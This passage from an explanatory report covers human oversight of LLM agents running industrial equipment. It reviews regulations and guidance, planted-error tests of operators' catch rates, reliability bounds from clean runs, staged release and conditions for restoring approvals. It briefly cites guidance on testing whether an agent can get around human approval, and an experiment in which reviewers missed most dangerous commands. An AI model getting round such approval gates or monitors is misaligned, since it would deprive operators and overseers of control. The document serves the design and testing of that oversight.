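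The guidance uses "safety" to mean physical safety but doesn't define a safety decision. An LLM clearly shouldn't decide whether the heater's cut-off triggers at 89 °C. Choosing a wash temperature is harder to classify because it's a production decision that can become a safety problem if the liquid gets too hot. The most workable reading is that an agent may propose the temperature, but interlocks and people determine whether it is safe.

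The section on human oversight recommends involving operators and engineers in decisions, especially about critical operations. If a system only gives advice, that advice can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. CISA urges more caution when AI directly influences control, because a problem can grow before the operator knows about it. If AI is changing the control logic, CISA suggests bringing in a person based on safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state. For the tank, the change from plain water to caustic would be a natural trigger.

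The guidance recommends that plants be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must get before they do. Plants should also add the AI's possible failures to their safety procedures, including how to bypass or replace it. The log should identify the AI separately from people and other machines. These recommendations fit the fallbacks for the tank, though the guidance leaves each plant to define its own safe states.

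### Guidance on agents in 2026

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain released guidance specifically on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is much more direct about approval than the earlier text. It says that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when the agent needs human approval. This agrees with the earlier conclusion that an agent's uncertainty should be used only to add questions, not to remove them.

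Before deployment, organisations should grade the agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. While the agent is working, people should be able to monitor and interrupt it, and every high-impact action should require prior approval. Afterwards, they should be able to audit what the agent did and reverse it. The guidance's examples of actions that need approval are system resets, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records, which reflect its focus on office and business computing. For industrial equipment, it refers readers to the December 2025 principles.

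Some of this guidance needs care when the agent controls equipment. It suggests that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person join them for high-stakes ones. Leading models tend to make the same errors, so several agents may catch few that one would miss. The guidance also tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that would rule out using an agent for the caustic wash, or at least for steps 5 to 8.

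The Australian Signals Directorate repeated the core of this advice twice. On 24 July, it recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). On 11 August, in response to an incident, it recommended that a person review, approve and monitor what agents do (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

### Nuclear plants, process plants and robots

Sector rules are older and were not written for LLM agents. NUREG-0700, the NRC's guidelines for control rooms (third revision, 2020), is not a regulation, so a plant can justify a different design. The part most relevant to agents covers computer-based procedures, in which software displays a task's steps and may evaluate readings. Under these guidelines, the operator controls the pace and order of the steps and can override the computer's evaluation. Where automation carries out the work, the displays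 should let operators follow what it is doing.

IEC 61511 is the process industry's standard for automatic safety systems, such as the tank's separate temperature cut-off. Companies analyse the hazards, then give each safety function a required level of reliability. At the lowest level, the function must fail fewer than one in ten times when it is needed, and at the next level fewer than one in a hundred. Companies must test the function at intervals and compare its performance in use with what the design assumed. The standard contains little about approving ordinary production steps, because it is meant to protect people when those steps go wrong.

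ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots. Its first part is for robot manufacturers, and its second is for companies that build robots into production lines. In automatic operation, nobody approves the robot's movements, and guards or sensors protect people. When someone has to move the robot from inside the guarded area, they hold a switch that allows slow movement only while it is pressed halfway. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot. The person in effect gives permission continuously, which works for a movement that lasts seconds but would be impractical for a wash.

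| Instrument | Whom it binds, and from when | Before a step | During a step | After a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Let people understand the system and decline to use it | Let people override it or stop it safely | Let people reverse its output |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Mainly manufacturers, from 20 January 2027 | Make sure nobody is in danger when the machine starts | Keep the stop controls working | Prevent a hazardous restart |
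| CISA's guidance, December 2025 | Nobody, advice to infrastructure operators | Test away from live equipment and set safe limits | Involve a person in active control | Log the AI's decisions separately |
| Agent guidance, May 2026 | Nobody, advice to developers, vendors and users | Grade actions and choose the approval points | Get approval for high-impact actions | Audit and, if possible, reverse |
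| NUREG-0700 | Nobody directly, guidance for NRC reviewers since 2020 | Show the operator the step and its conditions | Leave pace, order and override to the operator | Show the result |
| IEC 61511 | Companies whose law, permit or contract refers to it, current edition from 2016 | Analyse hazards and set reliability targets | Act automatically when a limit is crossed | Test the function and review failures |
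| ISO 10218 | Robot makers and integrators on the same terms, revised in 2025 | Assess risks and install protection | Stop when someone enters or releases the switch | Require a deliberate reset |

### Power to intervene, but no required catch rate

All seven texts provide for some way to intervene, though in IEC 61511 the main intervention is automatic. They say much less about which steps a person must approve. The AI Act names only biometric identification. The agent guidance gives a principle and a few examples from computing. The Machinery Regulation and ISO 10218 are more specific, but they specify situations, such as restarting a machine or working with a guard open, rather than steps in a task. None of the seven establishes whether the tank's agent may add caustic without a person's approval.

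None of these laws, standards or guidance documents sets a minimum share of errors that a human reviewer must catch. Several call for measurements of the AI system. CISA wants operators to know how often the AI will raise false alarms or miss something, and the Australian Signals Directorate wants tests of whether an agent can get around human approval. Neither agency asks for a measure of how often the reviewer approves something dangerous.

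The invented figures for draining the tank, where a harmful request comes about once every two years, show the size of this gap. If the operator at one factory misses one in ten harmful requests, which is about the limit for the lowest level in IEC 61511, a harmful draining gets through once in 20 years. If the operator at a second factory misses 86%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, one gets through roughly every two years and four months. Both factories have a trained person, a clear screen and a stop button. A regulator might argue that the second factory's oversight fails Article 14's requirement to be "effective", but the Act gives no number to support the argument.

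### Whether the site should decide

There is a good case for leaving these choices to the people who run the site. They know details that no lawmaker could list for every plant, such as today's residue or the valve that the washing circuit shares with the pipe to the food line. A general rule could easily require checks at the wrong steps, as requiring approval for every write would in the tank job. If the law set a catch rate, a factory that rarely receives harmful requests would need decades of ordinary work to show that it met the rate.

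A site saves money when checks are quick, while its workers and neighbours bear much of the harm from poor ones. It may also not understand its own hazards, as the explosion at T2 Laboratories showed. Smaller companies may accept a supplier's default settings, including one that approves a step if nobody responds. An inspector who reads only the written procedure can't tell a good check from a poor one.

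*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours a proposal by the scholar Green to move from human to institutional oversight. An organisation would have to justify its use of an AI system and evaluate it, and the decision would then go to democratic review and approval. Democratic review would be excessive for a tank wash, but requiring the organisation to produce evidence would address the main weakness of leaving everything to the site.

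IEC 61511 already takes roughly this approach to automatic protection. The company decides which functions it needs, but it has to write down its reasons, set a target for each function and show that the equipment meets it. The same approach would suit human approvals. The factory would choose the approval gates for its tank and keep the grading table for inspectors. For any gate whose failure could injure someone, it would also have to measure how often its operators catch planted errors, and add physical protection if they catch too few. This would leave the details to people who know the tank, but they could not assume that on-screen approval makes it safe.

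## Testing the checks and reducing them with experience

Harmful requests are too rare in ordinary work for a factory to learn how often its operators catch them. In the tank example, which uses invented figures, a harmful request to drain the tank comes only about once every two years. The factory therefore has to plant errors that look real but can't hurt anyone, and count how many the operators catch. It also needs good records of the agent's own errors to decide when an approval is no longer worth the operator's time.

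### Planting errors in the tank job

To test the operator, the confirmation gate can create a false request and show it on the usual screen. If the operator approves it, the gate has no command to send, so the equipment is unaffected. Fixed limits already block impossible values, so the false requests should contain values that are permitted but wrong for that day's conditions.

| Planted error (invented example) | What the operator should do | Why it does no harm |
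|---|---|---|
| A request for 80 °C when the shift log says residue burns on at 75 °C | Refuse | The gate has nothing to release |
| A request to drain through the wrong valve | Refuse | The gate has nothing to release |
| A level of 900 litres on the screen that asks for caustic | Refuse, then read the gauge glass | The controller and interlocks still receive the true level |
| A numbered card inside the empty tank at step 1 | Report the number | The water is locked off, and a supervisor removes the card |

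Tests that use false readings need the most care. An operator who sees a false reading of 900 litres might add water by hand, so the test should end as soon as the operator touches another control or a real alarm sounds. The factory should also count how many correct requests its operators refuse, because an operator who refuses every request will also catch every planted error.

If the operators catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their observed detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 90%. The interval would be 44% to 97% if they caught 8 of 10, and 74% to 85% if they caught 160 of 200.

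Fifty tests are enough to show that the 5-euro check is worth keeping. Without a check, the expected loss from draining the tank was 100 euros a run, so a catch rate between 66% and 90% saves 66 to 90 euros a run. But 50 tests are too few to tell whether a new screen has raised the rate from 80% to 85%.

The tests should take place during ordinary shifts, including busy ones, because detection can decline over time in ways that a test on a quiet morning would not show. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. CASRA's security research newsletter, *Science Security* (2018), describes a similar effect at airports, where baggage screeners with a high workload detected fewer threats after only ten minutes.

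### Threat images in airport baggage

For decades, airport X-ray machines have occasionally added a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag to test whether screeners notice it, a method called threat image projection. The method is a regulated part of cabin-baggage screening in Britain, and QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* says the company has supported it for over 20 years.

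A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the image was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added picture. If the screener doesn't respond to a test image in time, a message reports the miss, as Hofer and Schwaninger explain.

The largest set of results comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 1,199,838 inserted threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The machines were set to add a threat to 2.9% of bags. The researchers checked the screeners' scores against 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

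Screeners who found more of the inserted images also found more of the real items. A screener one standard deviation above the average had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. However, screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the inserted images, so a score of 90% on inserted images doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons.

Judging one person reliably takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 inserted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 214 inserted threats on average.

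The method has several side effects:

- Screeners can come to recognize the pictures. The average score rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of this was skill and how much was familiarity. They advise replacing the easiest pictures when the average approaches 90%, because above that the scores no longer separate good screeners from very good ones.
- Some pictures look fake. In an earlier study, screeners at one airport judged about a third of them unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that such images may undermine the method.
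- After the machine reports that no test image was present, a screener may wrongly assume that the bag is safe.
- Some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores, which gives people a reason to learn the test instead of the job.

More frequent threats can also help, because people miss rare items more often than common ones. For the tank, one planted error a week would be about a hundred times as frequent as the real harmful drain requests. This may well make the operator more alert, but the measured catch rate would then hold only while the tests continue, so a factory that measured 80% couldn't keep assuming that rate after it stopped testing.

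The tank also produces far fewer requests than an airport has bags to check. Three approvals on each of 250 days make 750 a year, so planting errors at the airport's rate would give about 22 tests a year. Reaching 50 tests would take more than two years, and judging one operator would take longer still. A site this small can plant errors somewhat more often and add tests on a simulator. It should use the results to improve the screen and the workload, not to judge individual operators.

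Covert tests are also useful, because inserted pictures test only how well a person reads the screen. The numbered card in the tank is the equivalent of a covert test here, because an operator who approves step 1 without looking inside can't report the number.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent has completed 300 washes without an error. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because an agent that errs once in 1,000 runs will usually get through 300 without a mistake. If the error rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which for more than about 30 runs is close to

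3 / n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written for surgeons, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. Surgeons, like plant managers, can be tempted to call a technique safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

| Clean washes in a row | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Time needed at 250 washes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 3 months |
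| 300 | 1% | 14 months |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 12 years |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 120 years |

With 3/n in place of p in the earlier cost rule, p × d × L > c, the factory can drop an approval after about

n = 3 × d × L / c

clean runs. Take a catch rate d of 80% and an approval whose cost c is 2 euros of the operator's time. If the loss L from overfilling the tank with water is 100 euros, the approval for filling can go after 120 clean runs, or about six months. If hot caustic down the wrong drain costs 50,000 euros, the approval for draining can go after 60,000 clean runs, which would take 240 years.

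Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to using upper bounds in decisions like this. They argue that deliberately pessimistic estimates can backfire in later calculations, and prefer a candid estimate that uses everything the analyst knows. A candid estimate of the error rate might be a third of the bound. The approval for filling could then be dropped after 40 runs, but dropping the one for draining would still take 80 years, so the objection makes no practical difference at either step.

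*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such bounds is more cautious than the 95% confidence level suggests. Adding a 1% bound for each of the tank's eight steps would give an 8% bound for the whole wash. Counting whole washes is better, because 300 washes with no error at any step support a 1% bound for the whole wash.

### Errors that don't reach the record

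A wash that ended well may still contain an error by the agent. If the agent asked to drain the tank through the wrong valve and the operator refused, the check worked, but the run must not count as error-free. Otherwise, runs that went well only because the operator stepped in would count as evidence that the operator is no longer needed.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises checking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. If the factory's checks catch only half of the agent's errors, 300 runs with no detected errors support an upper bound of 2% on the error rate instead of 1%.

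The log needs enough detail to distinguish types of error. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that records that count failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when analysts try to use them cautiously. For a car's safety monitor, braking needlessly and failing to brake are very different failures. The tank's log should likewise separate needless stops from harmful requests. It should also record the software version with every decision, as the car logs in their example do.

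The rule of three also assumes that the runs are independent. If all 300 washes followed the same easy product, they are closer to one test repeated 300 times. Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence. The count should include runs from every product, shift and season in which the agent will work without approval.

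A single failure considerably increases the number of runs needed to support a 1% bound. The agent needs 300 runs with no failures, about 474 with one and about 630 with two. Salako and Zhao reach a similar conclusion with more elaborate methods in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022).

After a failure, engineers usually fix the cause and may want to restart the count of runs from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and to assume that the fix changed nothing. With the simple bound used here, which rule is more conservative depends on when the failure happened. Starting again requires 300 more runs. Keeping the count requires 464 more if the failure came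 at run 10, but 184 more if it came at run 290. Cautious engineers can apply whichever rule requires more runs.

### Why a change weakens the record

The 300 clean washes are evidence only about one model doing one kind of job on one tank. A new version of the model may make mistakes that the old one never made, even if it scores better on average. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says testing supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested, and that each new version of a self-driving car's software needs some road testing of its own. New equipment can also lead to new mistakes. An agent that learned from its instructions that the level settles within a minute may misread a new sensor whose reading takes five minutes to settle.

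But throwing away all earlier experience can be wasteful. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticize the habit of reusing old evidence either completely or not at all. In their example, a self-driving car has driven through autumn and winter without a failure and must now drive in spring and summer. The assessor is 90% confident that the new conditions are no worse. Under those assumptions, 1,000 failure-free runs from the old seasons replace about 120 in the new ones.

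Adding old runs helps only up to a point, because the assessor still can't be sure the seasons are comparable. With 200 clean runs in the new season, the assessor's guaranteed confidence that the car meets its target is 84% without old runs and 90% with 1,000 of them, after which it levels off.

The example covers new conditions for an unchanged car. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes for later work, so the exchange rate of roughly eight to one does not apply to a new language model. For the tank, old washes might earn some credit toward a similar product, but a new model should start from zero. This makes it very hard to build long records, since companies often replace their models within a year. An agent that gets a new model every year will never complete more than 250 washes on one version, so its bound will never fall much below 1.2%.

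### Four stages of release

A staged release gives a new agent more freedom as evidence of its safety grows. Salako and Muhammad summarize a method by Bishop and colleagues for self-driving cars, which bases each stage of deployment on a cautious prediction of failure-free operation over a limited period. Risk stays small at first, and safe operation then supports a larger next stage. The stages for the tank could look like this.

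| Stage (invented example) | What the agent does | What people do | When a step can move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Washes a simulated tank | Add faults such as leaks and stuck valves | After 300 simulated washes without a harmful command |
| Advice only | Recommends each command | Decide for themselves, then compare and act | After 60 real washes, covering every product, without harmful advice |
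| Action with approval | Acts after a yes | Approve every write, with planted errors among the requests | When the record meets the cost rule and people can see and stop an error in time |
| Action with notice | Acts and reports | Watch, and stop it if necessary | The last stage |

Simulated washes test the agent against faults that would be dangerous to create on purpose, but they don't count towards the 3/n bound for the real tank, because the simulator contains only the problems its builders thought of. In the advice stage, operators should write down their own decision before they see the agent's, because automation bias could otherwise make the agent look more reliable in the record than it is.

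Each step moves to lighter checks separately. Someone who isn't responsible for production targets should confirm each move, after checking that the log is complete, the fallback works and the rate at which operators catch errors is known.

### The Fadhili gas plant

The Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia, owned by the oil company Aramco, introduced its AI agents gradually. The agents are trained controllers rather than language models. They run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas by washing it with a liquid called amine.

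According to Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese company that developed the agents, engineers built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents in it and evaluated their reliability. They then introduced them in three phases, section by section, until the agents controlled the unit's core process. They connected the agents to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions. Engineer Live's *AI agency*, a trade-press account, adds that the underlying interlocks remained intact.

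Yokogawa claims that the plant uses 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, that the process is more stable, and that operators intervene by hand much less often. Yokogawa, the supplier, announced these initial results with its customer while the detailed evaluation was still under way.

Fewer interventions could mean that the agents control the process well, or that operators have stopped questioning them. Planted errors would help distinguish the two. Yokogawa's announcement doesn't mention planted errors, error counts, conditions for moving from one phase to the next, or a stage in which the agents only gave advice. Fadhili is therefore a good model for the order of work, with the simulator first and the interlocks left alone, but it doesn't show how much evidence another plant would need.

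### Two steps of the tank job

Filling the tank with water (step 3) passes through all four stages. A new agent needs approval for every write, so at first the operator approves even a cold-water fill. After 120 clean fills under the cost rule, the agent fills the tank and sends a notice. If it later makes a mistake, the controller still shuts the valve at 1,000 litres, and the worst result is water on the floor. Eventually the notice can be dropped too, which matches the original grading of this step.

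Adding caustic (step 5) goes through simulation, advice and approval, and stays at approval. Even 120 years of error-free washes would only show that the agent probably errs less than once in 10,000 runs. One of those errors could burn somebody, and the cost rule doesn't apply to injuries.

Even a perfect record couldn't replace the operator's check of the plant, because it can't show whether a mechanic has reopened the food line today. A factory that wants to reduce the operator's work at this step should change the equipment, for example by removing a section of pipe between the tank and the food line during every wash, and then grade the step again.

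### When a check has to come back

Before the factory removes a check, it should write down the conditions for restoring it, because after months without trouble people will tend to explain away the first warning.

| Event (invented example) | What comes back | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version or new instructions for the agent | Simulation, then approval for every write | Each step has met the cost rule again |
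| A new pump, valve or sensor | Approval at the steps that depend on it | Those steps have a new record |
| A new product or cleaner | Advice only, then approval at the steps it affects | The record covers the new material |
| One harmful request or action | Approval at that step and any other with the same cause | Engineers have fixed the cause, and the step has met the stricter count |
| A failed sensor that would have revealed an error | Approval at the steps where people rely on it | Someone has repaired and tested it |
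| Operators catch clearly fewer planted errors | Fewer tanks per operator, and a second person at grave steps | A new round of tests shows recovery |

If the catch rate falls, the factory should respond differently than it would to the other events, because the weakness is in the check, and more approvals could make it worse. The factory should also repeat the planted errors after it changes the approval screen or the shift pattern, even if the agent is the same.

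The operator on shift should be able to restore an approval quickly and alone, and the gate should restore it automatically when the model's version number changes. If the alarm is false, the factory has lost two minutes of the operator's time per wash.
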